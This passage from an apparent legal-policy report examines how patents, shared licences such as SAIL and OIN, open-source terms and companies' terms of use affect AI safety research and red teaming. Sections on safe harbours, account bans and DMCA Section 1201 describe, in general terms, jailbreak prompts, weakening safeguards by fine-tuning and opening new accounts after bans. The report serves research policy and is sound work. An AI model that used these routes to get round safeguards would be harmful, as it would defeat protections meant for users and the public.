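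In Germany, whether the company in the fourth case is exempt depends on what it is testing. If it tries out the patented method to see whether it makes chatbots less honest, the exemption should apply, despite the company's commercial motives. If it has already adopted the method and is checking its own chatbot before release, training the chatbot was ordinary commercial use, and no exemption covers it. Nor is a company exempt if it uses somebody else's patented lie detector as a routine check on its products. In the US, all of these uses infringe.

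The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. A developer who already knows the result and repeats a test only to satisfy a regulator might not qualify for the UK's research exemption under *Monsanto*, though a German court would probably be more generous after *Klinische Versuche II*. The UPC's separate exemption for regulatory tests, in Article 27(d), covers only medicines.

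### State universities and government contractors

US state universities are immune from patent suits for damages, whatever kind of research they do. The Supreme Court confirmed this immunity in *Florida Prepaid v. College Savings Bank* (1999), when it struck down a statute Congress had passed to remove it.

Knowledge Ecology International, a non-profit that campaigns on intellectual property, warns that a later court could take this immunity away. Its *Experimental Use Patent Exception* (2024) notes that the 1999 vote was 5 to 4 and that only one of those nine justices, Clarence Thomas, still serves. The danger is probably smaller than this suggests, because in 2020 the Court relied on the same precedent to strike down the equivalent copyright statute, and no justice dissented.

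Despite this immunity, a patent owner can ask a federal court to order university officials to stop infringing, and such an order could end a project as surely as damages could.

Work for the federal government is protected differently. Under section 1498 of Title 28, if a contractor uses a patented invention for the government and with its "authorization or consent", the patent owner cannot sue the contractor or get an injunction, and can only seek compensation from the United States in the Court of Federal Claims. This would protect an AI laboratory that a federal agency hired to test models for dangerous abilities, provided that the contract gave the government's consent. Many federal contracts include a standard clause that gives this consent.

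A research grant gives less reliable protection. Duke argued that a grant from the Office of Naval Research protected some of its work on the lasers. The trial judge accepted this without examining the grant's terms. The Federal Circuit sent the question back, holding that a grant might include the government's consent but that a court could not assume it did. A university that relies on a federal grant should therefore check whether the grant's terms authorise the use of patented inventions, and whether the work is done for the government or only funded by it.

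Duke also argued that the government had a licence to the patents. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, the government generally receives a free licence to use inventions that universities make with federal money, and it can let others use them on its behalf. Madey's patents mentioned government rights, but Duke had not produced the contracts that defined those rights. A laboratory could make the same argument about an AI method developed with a federal grant, but the licence would help only while the laboratory was working on the government's behalf.

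### Whether the US exemption should be wider

Supporters of a wider exemption appeal to the bargain behind patents, in which inventors disclose their inventions in return for a temporary monopoly. WIPO's *Draft Reference Document* treats a research exemption as implicit in that bargain, because other people should be able to check whether the invention works as described. Disclosure is less useful if people may read a patent but not try the method.

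This argument is especially strong for safety research. Duan (2024), a law professor, gives the examples of researchers looking for security flaws in patented software or safety problems with a patented drug. Under *Madey*, the owner of a patent on a training method could in principle use it to stop experiments that would show the method is dangerous. The owner has an obvious interest in doing so, and could refuse a licence to its critics while granting one to everybody else.

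Knowledge Ecology International adds that AI could produce a flood of new patent applications, making it harder to do anything without risking an infringement claim. It wants an exemption for all research, including research by companies such as Microsoft as well as universities such as Harvard. That exemption would be too broad for machine learning, because almost everything a company does before it releases a model, including the main training run, could count as research. A patent on a training method would then be worth very little, since companies use the method before release and sell only the resulting model.

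Critics of *Madey* also feared that it would drive research abroad. AI research could move more easily than most, since a researcher in Boston can rent computers in Frankfurt. The Federal Circuit has held that nobody uses a patented method "within the United States" unless every step takes place there. Training entirely in Germany might therefore avoid infringing a US patent on the method, and Germany's exemption would cover research on the method. Bringing the trained weights back to the United States could still infringe under the rules on imported products.

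Patent owners have reasons to prefer the present law. Some inventions, such as laboratory instruments, are sold almost entirely to researchers, so an exemption for research that uses them would leave the inventor with almost nobody to charge. A company that sells a patented tool for inspecting AI models could be in this position. Owners also worry that people would abuse an exemption. Santos notes that infringement of method patents is already hard to detect and suggests that a reformed European exemption should let owners monitor whether people who rely on it are using their inventions lawfully.

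The American Intellectual Property Law Association (AIPLA), which represents patent lawyers among others, accepts that Congress should write a narrow exemption into the statute. Under the approach AIPLA (2024) proposed to the Patent Office, a court would first decide whether the defendant had infringed an enforceable patent. The defendant could then avoid liability by proving that it was merely experimenting on the invention.

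An exemption of this kind would protect the student and the company that tests the patented method. Owners would lose little, because discovering a flaw in the method does not take away their customers. The exemption would not protect the university that uses the method as a tool or the non-profit that publishes code. Because it depends on what people study rather than why, it would also protect a reckless laboratory that experimented on the method to build a more dangerous system.

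An exemption might have only a modest practical effect, because surveys find that most scientists already ignore patents. It would probably mainly help institutions whose lawyers do check for patents, and researchers whose findings a patent owner has a reason to suppress.

Congress has considered the idea several times without adopting it. A 1990 bill proposed a general research exemption, and a 2002 bill proposed one for genetic research and diagnostic tests. In a 2024 notice, the Patent Office asked specifically about the present law's effects on AI, but it can only advise and has no power to create an exemption.

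The Intellectual Property Owners Association, a trade group, lists no general research exemption among the intellectual property bills in its *119th Congress* (August 2026). The closest is the Fair Seeds for Farmers Act, which would abolish ordinary patents on plants and cancel contract terms that restrict research on seeds. The RESTORE Patent Rights Act would make things harder for researchers by creating a presumption that a patent owner who wins in court should get a permanent injunction. Both bills were still in committee in August and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January 2027.

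## Whether shared licences, pledges and open-source terms protect open AI projects

The United States has no general research exemption, so an open project there depends largely on the permission of patent owners. Some owners give permission in advance by joining a shared licence, making a public promise or releasing code on open-source terms. These arrangements bind only the owners who take part, and some arrangements help only projects that also join.

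### What SAIL's members license to one another

Anthropic, Genentech, IBM, Meta and Microsoft launched SAIL, the Shared AI License Foundation (2026), in April 2026. Its members share a cross-licence for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. Under section 1.1 of the membership agreement, as Mondaq describes it, each member gives every other member a worldwide, royalty-free licence to make and use "Covered AI Technologies". Members also forgive one another's past infringement where the licence would now allow the same conduct.

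Legal 500's *Beyond Defensive IP* (2026) explains that the agreement starts from nearly every patent a member owns or can license, then licenses those that someone would infringe by making, using or providing the covered technology. Members do not pick which patents to contribute. A member with no patents signs the same grant, so the membership fee would be the only cost to a non-profit that patents nothing.

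The agreement defines a foundation model as one that its developer trained on broad data at scale, that has general abilities suited to many distinct tasks, and that can support particular applications without complete retraining. The agreement sets no minimum size and does not define "broad" or "at scale".

The covered field also includes software designed mainly to train or adapt such models, to test and monitor them, to connect them to other programs, or to provide "safety mechanisms, capability controls, or oversight capabilities". This covers a large part of AI safety work, probably including tools that check a language model's answers for deception and training methods that protect its refusals. The field excludes hardware, user interfaces, end-user applications and versions of a model built for one specialised field. If IBM had patents on a training method and on a chip, the other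 members could use the method but not the chip.

One clause in the SAIL agreement could affect defendants who never joined. Members agree not to argue, in disputes with outsiders, that SAIL's zero royalty is relevant to a reasonable royalty or to an injunction. An outsider sued by a member would want to make that argument, because an owner that licenses its patent to ten companies for free will struggle to show that only an injunction can protect it. The outsider can still try, since it has not signed the agreement, but Mondaq notes that the clause's effect on non-members is untested.

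### Whether the licence reaches people who download a model

Many companies publish open weights, the trained parameters of a model, for anyone to download. SAIL protects members that publish weights more than it protects the people who use them. According to Mondaq, the release for past infringement extends to a member's customers and distributors, but the licence for future use does not. Legal 500 interprets the agreement the same way and adds that members cannot sublicense. Someone who downloads weights for free is at best in the position of a customer, so the licence would not cover their future use.

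Suppose that Meta releases a model and IBM has a patent on a step the model performs whenever it runs. SAIL licenses Meta, but a user in the United States would have to rely on patent exhaustion, the rule that a patent owner cannot use the patent to control an article after an authorised sale. The Federal Circuit has applied this rule to blood glucose meters that the patent owner's side gave away, so it might not matter that the model is free. But in *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013) the Supreme Court held that exhaustion did not allow a farmer to grow new patented soybeans from ones he had bought. A user who copies the weights onto a hundred servers, or posts an altered version, seems to be in a similar position.

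Fine-tuning, which means training a downloaded model further, carries out a training method again, and a right to use the model does not obviously include a right to use IBM's method of training it. Downloaders could join SAIL themselves, but few hobbyists or small laboratories would pay the fee.

### Suspension and the one-way exit

SAIL relies on defensive suspension to discourage lawsuits between members. Under section 2.3, a member loses its licence thirty days after written notice, unless it ends the offending action first, if it:

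- sues another member for patent infringement over that member's covered AI technology;
- challenges the validity or enforceability of another member's licensed patent, except in response to such a suit;
- materially helps an outsider to do either.

A member also loses its licence immediately if the US government puts it on a restricted-party list and export law forbids the licence. In every case, the suspended member must keep licensing its own patents to the other members.

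The rule on validity challenges is awkward for open projects, which benefit whenever anyone gets a weak patent cancelled. A non-profit inside SAIL that helped someone else challenge a member's patent by collecting old papers might lose its licence.

The licence a member grants is permanent and binds anyone who later buys the patents, but the licence it receives normally ends when it leaves. A member that withdraws voluntarily after paying for at least three years keeps its licence, but only to patents with an earliest priority date (roughly, the first filing date) before its withdrawal. At the standard fee of $25,000 a year, lasting protection therefore costs at least $75,000. A member loses its licence entirely if it is expelled for not paying or, in most cases, if it is bought by an outside company that fails to join within six months, although there is an exception for purchases by financial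 investors.

These terms prevent a company from joining, getting licences from the other members, and then leaving to sue with its own patents. They protect later members less. According to Legal 500's description of section 2.5, a departing member's patents stay licensed to those who are members when it leaves, so a project that joined a year later would apparently get no licence from it.

### Members, absentees and the count of 33,000

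SAIL had eleven members by 23 November 2026: the five founders plus eBay, TD Bank, Block, Figma, Canon and Fujitsu. In April, *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* (Scherer, 2026) listed OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI as notable absentees, and none has joined since. SAIL's manager told Scherer that it had not ruled out Chinese members but did not want to admit companies with a history of disregarding intellectual property.

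According to the foundation's launch statement, its members had acquired or filed 33,000 patent families since 2019, on any subject. Scherer also mistakenly reported that the first nine members held more than 33,000 patents on foundational AI. Canon's entry raised the total to more than 62,000, according to Mondaq's *Boards, Tiers, and Who Controls the Pool*, but a patent on a printer, for example, increases the total without extending what the licence covers.

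Scherer's own article contains better figures, from a LexisNexis analysis of which patents would probably qualify:

| Member | Share of its portfolio likely to qualify | Share of all qualifying patents |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 4.3% | 60.2% |
| Microsoft | 3% | 31.7% |
| Meta | 1.7% | – |
| Anthropic | 41.2% | 0.3% |

IBM and Microsoft together own about 92% of the qualifying patents. If 3% to 4.3% of the 33,000 families qualified, as in those two portfolios, members would have shared roughly 1,000 to 1,400 families at launch. That is still a useful number of licences for one fee, but it does not include Google's patents on dropout and the transformer, which an open project has more reason to worry about than most of IBM's.

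### Open Invention Network and its list of packages

Google does belong to Open Invention Network (OIN), which runs the older shared licence that SAIL's organisers used as a model. OIN has protected Linux and related open-source software since 2005 and has more than 4,000 members. In January 2026 it launched a new agreement, OIN 2.0, which more than 100 organisations signed, including Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba (Open Invention Network, 2026). According to Open Invention Network's *Protect the Open Source Technologies You Rely On*, individuals and organisations with revenue below $10 million pay nothing, and the largest companies pay $24,000 a year. A small AI project can therefore afford OIN much more easily than SAIL.

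Under the *OIN 2.0 License Agreement*, members of Open Invention Network (OIN) license their patents to one another for the "Linux System" and can sell those patents only subject to these terms. A member may suspend its licence to another member that sues it over products that do substantially the same job as the Linux System. A member that sues over the Linux System itself also loses its licence to the patents OIN owns, which covers any product or service, not only the Linux System.

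The difficulty for AI is the definition of the Linux System. Open Invention Network's *Linux System* defines it as the software packages on a published list that are available under an open-source licence and distributed with Linux or for use with it. The definition also covers later versions of these packages, except for any new functions.

The list includes some AI software. In January 2022 Open Invention Network (2022) added ONNX, a file format for moving models between programs, and TVM, which translates models into efficient code for particular chips. Both help people run trained models. The listed versions date from 2019, and listing them would not extend the licence to a patent on training with human ratings.

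OIN has moved slowly since then. Its next update left out AI because OIN takes a measured approach to new technologies, according to Open Invention Network's *OIN community members gain access to more patents* (2024). Keith Bergelt, OIN's chief executive, told Patent Lawyer Magazine in 2025 that it was still working out which AI components to include. The January 2026 update added over 650 packages for purposes such as security, networking and cars, but the announcement did not mention AI among them. Open Invention Network's *August 2026 Insider* (2026) advertises OIN 2.0 as support for AI but names no AI packages. It is unclear whether the current list of 5,181 packages includes PyTorch or TensorFlow, the best-known libraries for training neural networks.

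A new safety project could nominate its own code, but would probably have to wait, because Open Invention Network's *New Open Source Package & Application Nomination Guidelines* (2025) asks for source code that is already widely adopted, such as packages that come with the major Linux distributions. A file of trained weights would not fit these guidelines because it is not source code.

### OpenAI's pledge and other promises not to sue

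A patent owner can also make a non-assertion pledge, a public promise not to enforce certain patents. In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI promises to use its patents only defensively, so long as the other party does not threaten or assert a claim against OpenAI, start a proceeding, help anyone else to do so, or "engage in activities that harm us or our users".

The wording largely supports the obvious criticism that these exceptions cancel the promise. They are not limited to patent disputes, so a newspaper that sued OpenAI over copyright would seem to lose its protection. The promise also doesn't define "harm". A rival that takes OpenAI's customers harms it in the ordinary sense of the word, and OpenAI might say the same of a safety group that published a way round its chatbot's safeguards. A court could limit the harm exception to hostile acts like the threats and lawsuits listed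 before it, but the safety group would have to be sued to find out.

The group might also struggle to enforce the pledge. It has signed no contract with OpenAI, so it would probably plead estoppel. In a US patent case, it would have to show that OpenAI's misleading conduct led it to believe it would not be sued, that it relied on this belief, and that it would now suffer material harm. OpenAI could answer that nobody should have relied on a promise with such wide exceptions. The pledge also has no term covering the sale of OpenAI's patents. At present the pledge matters little, because OpenAI has so few patents.

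Google made a more precise promise in 2013. Its Open Patent Non-Assertion Pledge named particular patents, beginning with ten on MapReduce, a way of spreading a calculation over many computers. Google promised not to sue people for using them in free or open-source software unless they attacked Google first, and to require any buyer of the patents to honour the pledge. The drawback of naming particular patents is that the pledge gives no protection against those not on the list.

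Numenta, a company that bases its AI on theories of the brain, promised not to assert its patents against independent versions of its "hierarchical temporal memory" technology if people used them only for research. It required a licence for commercial or production use. The promise gives American researchers roughly the research exemption that *Madey* denied them, but only for Numenta's patents. If a project using the technology wanted businesses to adopt its software, those businesses would need a licence.

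### What Apache, MIT and OpenMDW license

Most open projects rely on the licence that comes with the code. Three that people use for AI models differ considerably in how they treat patents:

| Licence | Patent permission | What a patent lawsuit ends |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Express, from each contributor | The patent licence for that work, if the user claims that the work infringes |
| MIT | Not mentioned; perhaps implied | Nothing in the text |
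| OpenMDW | Express, for the model and the material released with it | All the user's rights in the release, if the user sues first |

Under Apache 2.0, each contributor licenses those of its patent claims that its contribution necessarily infringes, alone or in combination with the project. So a company cannot add code to a project and then demand patent royalties from people who run that code. Google released the original transformer code, Tensor2Tensor, under Apache 2.0, which gives people who use it permission under any Google patent it necessarily infringes. A programmer who reads the paper and writes a transformer from scratch does not get that permission, even if the new program performs the same calculation.

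The MIT licence lets people "use, copy, modify" and sell the software "without restriction", but does not mention patents. Many lawyers think a court would find an implied patent licence in those words, because the owner could hardly permit the use and then sue over it. The scope of such a licence is uncertain, particularly for modified versions.

Apache 2.0 was written for software and applies to a "work of authorship". A file of weights may not qualify if Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright probably doesn't cover weights. Running the training code also infringes a patent on the training method in a way that the weights alone do not. A company that releases only weights under Apache 2.0 may therefore have given nobody permission to repeat the training.

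The Linux Foundation's OpenMDW licence is an attempt to deal with this. It covers a model's architecture, its parameters and any data, documents and software released with them, and grants permission under patents as well as copyright and other rights. By August 2026 the Linux Foundation had asked the Open Source Initiative, which decides whether licences meet its definition of open source, to approve version 1.1. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026) reports that much of the argument concerned a clause that ends a user's rights if they bring a copyright suit, because such clauses usually apply to patent suits. Dolan replied that the Initiative had accepted a comparable clause before.

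A licence can cover only the patents of the people who grant it. If five volunteers with no patents release a model under Apache 2.0, the licence's patent clause gives users no patent rights. The clause becomes valuable when a company with patents contributes to the model.

### Publishing first

Defensive publication, or publishing a method to create prior art against later patent applications, can affect patent owners who have not agreed to any licence or pledge. The publication needs a reliable date and enough detail for a skilled person to carry out the method. It also helps if examiners can find it. Open Invention Network's *OIN Overview* describes a service that paid to review such disclosures and file them in a database that patent offices search. Open Invention Network's *OIN strengthens patent defense with a searchable OIN 2.0 Linux System archive* (2026) describes a public archive,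 announced in May 2026, of more than 900 million lines of covered code, preserved with the archive Software Heritage.

How much publication protects a project depends on whether it comes before a patent application. Suppose a project invents a way to train models that admit their mistakes and publishes it on 1 March. If a company independently applied for a patent on 1 February, publication does not affect its application, which the project may not learn about for 18 months. If a company applies on 1 April, its application should fail. But it might still patent the method with an additional step, such as checking each admission with a second model, if that step is not obvious. The project could keep using the published version but would need permission to use the improved one.

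Projects can reduce this danger by publishing the variations they have thought of along with the main method, even those they don't plan to build. This takes little effort, but other laboratories could use the ideas, and a safety group may not want that if some of the variations would make models more dangerous.

### A five-person non-profit

Suppose five people in Boston run a non-profit on $500,000 a year. They start from open weights that a company released under Apache 2.0 and train them further with the invented three-step method, in which a second model scores the answers. They publish their training code and weights, also under Apache 2.0. They join OIN, which is free, while SAIL would cost them 5% of their budget each year.

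The table shows which patent owners these steps would bind, assuming each owner has a valid patent that covers some part of the project.

| Patent owner | Protection for the non-profit | Protection for people who download its model |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, in both SAIL and OIN | SAIL's licence, if the non-profit joins; OIN's for listed packages | No SAIL licence unless they join; perhaps exhaustion |
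| Google, in OIN only | OIN's licence for listed packages; Apache 2.0 for any Google code in the project | Apache 2.0 for the same code; OIN's licence if they join |
| OpenAI | Its pledge, with the exceptions | The same |
| The company behind the original weights | Apache 2.0, for patents that its release infringes | The same |
| A university that has signed nothing | None | None |
| An assertion entity that has signed nothing | None | None |

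SAIL is worth $25,000 to the group only if IBM or Microsoft would otherwise sue five people in Boston, and they almost certainly would not. Companies that might build products on the model have more reason to fear a lawsuit, but the non-profit's membership does not protect them. The group would probably do better to keep the money for legal advice.

SAIL covers many patents, but they belong to few owners, so joining it would only slightly improve the odds in the earlier calculation, which assumed fifty licences, each 98% likely. If eleven of the fifty owners were SAIL members and joining made their licences certain, the chance of getting all fifty would rise from 36% to 0.98^39, or about 45%.

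### Patents with no earlier licence

These arrangements protect least against patent assertion entities. Only a patent's owner can license it, and membership of SAIL or OIN is voluntary. An assertion entity makes its money from licence fees, so it has no reason to join and give them up. Neither suspension nor a countersuit would deter it, because it has no AI products.

A promise made by an earlier owner can bind such a firm. Suppose a start-up applied in 2018 for a patent on a training method and sells it to an assertion entity in 2027. If the start-up had joined SAIL in 2026, the buyer would take the patent subject to the licence and could not enforce it against members for covered technology. The buyer could still sue the Boston non-profit if the non-profit had not joined. If the start-up had joined no shared licence and made no other promise, the buyer could sue any user of the method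 until 2038.

Google, Canon and four other companies set up the LOT Network in 2014. If a member's patent passes to an assertion entity, the other members automatically receive a licence. Canon's *Partnership* reports that more than 70% of assertion entities' patents came from operating companies, so a network of this kind could in principle protect members against many of those patents. It does not cover patents that companies sold before joining, or patents whose owners never joined.

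Anthropic's experience shows that a shared licence offers little protection against patent holders who have not joined it. Neither the University of Tennessee's foundation nor Flinn is a member of SAIL, so the licence gave Anthropic no defence against their suits. SAIL's founders had predicted in their launch statement that some AI patents would inevitably end up with assertion entities.

Against an owner like this, a project can design around the patent, pay, or try to get the patent cancelled, possibly with outside help. According to a membership leaflet from Open Invention Network (OIN), it has helped members in over 65 cases by finding prior art and similar work, and its joint programme with Unified Patents, a company that challenges weak patents, had taken on 50 patents. The Linux Foundation (2024) also expanded its partnership with Unified Patents to defend open-source software. However,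 each challenge deals with only one patent, and the Patent Office now refuses many requests for review.

An assertion entity can still make a promise of its own, as Rothschild did after GNOME fought back.

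## Whether licences and terms of use hamper safety research

A researcher who wants to test a commercial chatbot for deception has to open an account and accept the company's terms of use, even if no patent covers the work. Companies can also enforce their terms far more easily than a patent. A company that objects to a researcher's tests can close the account the same day, while a patent owner has to discover the infringement, sue and persuade a judge to stop it.

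This is one reason to suspect that contracts and secrecy hamper safety research more than patents do. Another comes from biomedicine, where scientists lost more work to colleagues withholding materials than to patents. Celera's contracts also held back later research, while gene patents apparently did not.

### Outside testers and the risk of a ban

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) compared the policies of seven AI companies. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its flaws. One common method is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. The leading companies' terms prohibited jailbreaks and many other methods that outside testers use. The companies wanted to deter misuse, but they did not make clear when research was allowed. A tester checking whether a model refuses to explain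 how to make a weapon types the same words as somebody who wants to make one.

Losing an account can end more than one study, because researchers often need the same account for other work. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal discussions with people in the field to describe how researchers responded. Some waited to see how companies treated others before starting, or chose milder tests than they thought the risks warranted. Some shared their findings only with friends. Longpre and colleagues also reported a strong impression that knowing OpenAI's staff helped people get into its programme for outside researchers.

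These discussions cannot show how common the problem was. As Longpre and colleagues acknowledged, they left out anyone who was too worried to start, which would make deterrence look rarer than it was. But the people reporting the problem were also campaigning to change the rules.

A company could also sue a researcher for breach of contract, although it might struggle to show that a few thousand test prompts cost it much money. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, also allows civil suits against people who use a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have. The Supreme Court narrowed that law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because his job entitled him to use the database. The Court left open whether a contract can set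 the limits of a person's access, so the decision only partly reassures a researcher who breaks a chatbot's terms.

Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue people who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. Testers would have to report a flaw promptly, usually keep the details confidential for 90 days, and avoid other people's data. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would also try not to suspend accounts for such research, and would offer an appeal if it did. The company could not reserve sole discretion over who was acting in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic had.

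The legal promise depends on how a tester behaved, so a criminal who merely claimed to be a researcher would gain nothing from it. The technical promise is harder to keep, since a company that sees dangerous requests has to decide, before anyone can investigate, whether to block them. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. That would help a professor more than a volunteer with no institution.

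OpenAI responded to an early draft by extending its safe harbour to "academic model safety research", though the scope remained ambiguous. In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre presented the idea to policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) found that still no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

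In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which connects companies with outsiders who look for flaws in their systems, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that companies can adopt. HackerOne also offers a separate promise for traditional security research. According to CyberScoop, the AI promise builds on the Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking criminal charges over good-faith security research, and extends to work on AI safety and unintended outputs. Like a patent pledge, it protects researchers only from companies that make it. It is unclear whether any leading AI developer has done so.

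### Documented bans and feared lawsuits

The best-documented case concerns Reid Southen, an artist who tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce copyrighted images. After he reported his first results, Midjourney banned him and added a warning to its terms that users who tried to violate other people's intellectual property could face legal action. He opened two more accounts to continue the project, and Midjourney banned those too, without refunding his subscription fees. Southen finished the project, but the bans made it slower and more expensive.

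A team testing jailbreaks had hoped to do more with Baidu's chatbot Ernie, but left it out of the main experiment, partly because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts and partly because Ernie worked best in Chinese. The team ran a smaller test on Ernie instead. It also tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and did not report any trouble with those.

Boucher, who works on online trust and safety, also reported a ban for this kind of testing. Longpre and colleagues knew of suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research, with Midjourney responsible for the most. They withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so outsiders cannot check why the companies acted or how much work the researchers lost.

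Researchers still fear lawsuits, but no AI developer is known to have sued anyone for a good-faith safety test. The nearest example comes from The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged in its defence that the newspaper had in effect hacked ChatGPT to collect evidence.

Account bans are better documented than patent threats against open AI projects, of which there are no well-known examples. But nobody appears to have asked a random sample of AI safety researchers what has stopped or delayed their work, as Walsh and colleagues asked biomedical scientists. The bans affect research on somebody else's closed model. A group that trains its own model from open code does not need an account, but it could still infringe a patent.

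### Bypassing technical locks

A separate restriction in copyright law worried AI researchers. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) bans people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. The ban covers measures, such as passwords, that normally require information or a process, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access. Because the ban can apply to people with a lawful reason for access, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions every three years.

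In the cycle that ended in 2024, Jonathan Weiss requested an exemption for research on bias in generative AI. The Hacking Policy Council, which seeks legal protection for good-faith hackers, and other supporters wanted it to cover "trustworthiness" more broadly, including research on discriminatory or sexual outputs. An exemption for security research already existed, but the supporters feared that a court would not treat a biased answer as a security flaw. The opponents included the organisations responsible for the locks on DVDs and Blu-ray discs, which worried that the exemption would cover any disc player with AI in it.

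Shira Perlmutter, as Register of Copyrights, recommended refusing the request. She accepted that the research was important and probably did not infringe copyright. But the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) explains that she concluded Section 1201 was not blocking it. Supporters had described three barriers, and she doubted that any of them involved researchers bypassing a digital lock.

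Companies require an account, and a researcher who loses one may open another with a different card and phone number. A login system does control access, but a researcher who enters a valid password does not bypass it. Most of the trial courts that have considered the question agree. Hacking into the login system would count as bypassing it.

Companies also limit how many requests a user can send in a given time. To stay within such a limit, a user only has to hold back, not supply anything like a key. Researchers often program longer and longer pauses between attempts, which is closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it.

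The last barrier is the set of safeguards against harmful answers. A company may filter prompts and answers, add hidden instructions to each prompt, or train the model to refuse. None of these requires a key either, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get an answer. The model also processes a jailbreak the same way as any other prompt. Some researchers instead weaken the safeguards by fine-tuning the model. Because harmless fine-tuning can also weaken them by accident, the Register doubted that safety training was an effective lock.

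She also found that an exemption would not have solved the researchers' problem. It would have protected them from a Section 1201 claim, but the company could still have closed their accounts. She attributed the restrictions on the research to "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms". In Southen's case, for example, there was no evidence that Midjourney had threatened him with a Section 1201 claim for opening new accounts.

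The NTIA, the federal agency that advises the Office on exemptions, disagreed with the refusal. It thought one of the researchers' activities might fall under Section 1201, although it agreed with the Register about new accounts and request limits. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, adopted the Register's recommendation in full, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024).

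The refusal was partly good news for researchers. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson, the Office's general counsel, saying that the research "simply is not within the scope of 1201". The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* explains that the Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm this and was pleased that it did. The Register of Copyrights also worried that an exemption would imply that similar research outside its terms was illegal.

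Her reasoning does not bind a court, however, and it concerns only models that companies run on their own servers. A researcher who decrypts a model stored on a phone to study its weights could be liable if copyright protects something in the file, because decryption is one of the acts the statute lists. An exemption might cover the researcher's own decryption but would not cover distributing a tool that lets others do it, because Section 1201 restricts such tools separately. An open project that published its decryption code would therefore take a greater risk than a laboratory that kept the code private.

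The next set of exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030. In April 2026 GitHub was asking developers which problems with Section 1201 it should prioritise, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026). The U.S. Copyright Office has since grouped the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes, and supporters must submit their first evidence by 7 December 2026, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). It is unclear whether any of the ten concerns AI safety research. A new petition would need better evidence than the last one, such as a case in which a researcher abandoned a specific study because of Section 1201 rather than the risk of a ban.

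### Bans on building competing models

Some terms restrict what people may build with a model, as well as how they may test it. Stability AI publishes the weights of its image generators, but its community licence forbids anyone to use a core model "or its outputs, to create a 'new' model architecture". ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Competing Foundational Models*, which reproduces the wording from a document last updated in May 2026, notes that the ban applies to noncommercial users too. The licence allows people to fine-tune or retrain Stability AI's models, but it does not precisely define a new architecture.

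OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models to develop competing ones. Meta went further in its 2023 licence for Llama 2, which barred people from using the model's outputs to improve any other large language model. Its 2024 licence for Llama 3.1 dropped that ban but required anyone who distributed a model trained on the outputs to begin that model's name with "Llama".

Such terms can affect ordinary safety research because researchers often train a small model on a larger one's answers. For example, a team might ask a commercial model 50,000 questions and train a small model to imitate the answers. If the large model flatters its users, the team can test whether the small one does the same. The team can also inspect the small model's weights and, because training it takes little compute, retrain it hundreds of times with different data.

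The table shows how two kinds of ban might apply to this study and three others. The answers are predictions, because courts have hardly tested such terms.

| Study | Ban on competing models | Ban on new architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small model of standard design on a larger model's answers | Depends on whether the small model competes | Probably allowed |
| Training a classifier on the answers to detect deception | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
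| Using a commercial model's scores to train a general-purpose chatbot | Probably forbidden if the team releases the chatbot | Probably allowed if the chatbot's design is not new |
| Training a new kind of model, designed to be easier to inspect, on the answers | Depends on how capable it is and who can use it | Apparently forbidden |

A ban on competing models is riskier for an open project than for a closed laboratory. A small model that stays on a university's computers competes with nobody, but if the university publishes it, anyone can use it instead of paying for the original, and the company that owns the original has a better argument that it competes.

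As with testing, a company is more likely to close an account than to sue, given the lack of lawsuits that Henderson and Lemley noted. But losing access halfway through could ruin a study that needs 50,000 answers from one model.

### What outsiders cannot study

A company that lets researchers test its model freely may still show them only the finished answers. Some research needs the logits, the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next word. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of beginning its reply to a question with a dangerous word. A researcher who asks the question 1,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing that word (1 − 0.9999^1,000). With the full set of logits, the researcher could calculate the word's probability after asking once.

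Longpre and colleagues noted that researchers also often lack the base model, which is the model before a company trains it to be helpful and safe. Without it, nobody outside the company can measure what the safety training changed. Researchers often lack a fixed version too, so they cannot repeat an experiment once the company has altered or withdrawn the model.

Even an apparently simple refusal can be hard to interpret. The model may have refused, or a separate filter may have blocked the question before it reached the model. The distinction matters for safety because a model that depends on a filter becomes dangerous if somebody steals the weights and runs it without one.

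Other questions require data that companies rarely share. A model may do well on a safety test because the test was in its training data, and outsiders cannot check this without seeing that data. A tester can show that a chatbot sometimes encourages self-harm, but would need the company's logs to measure how often it does so in ordinary use.

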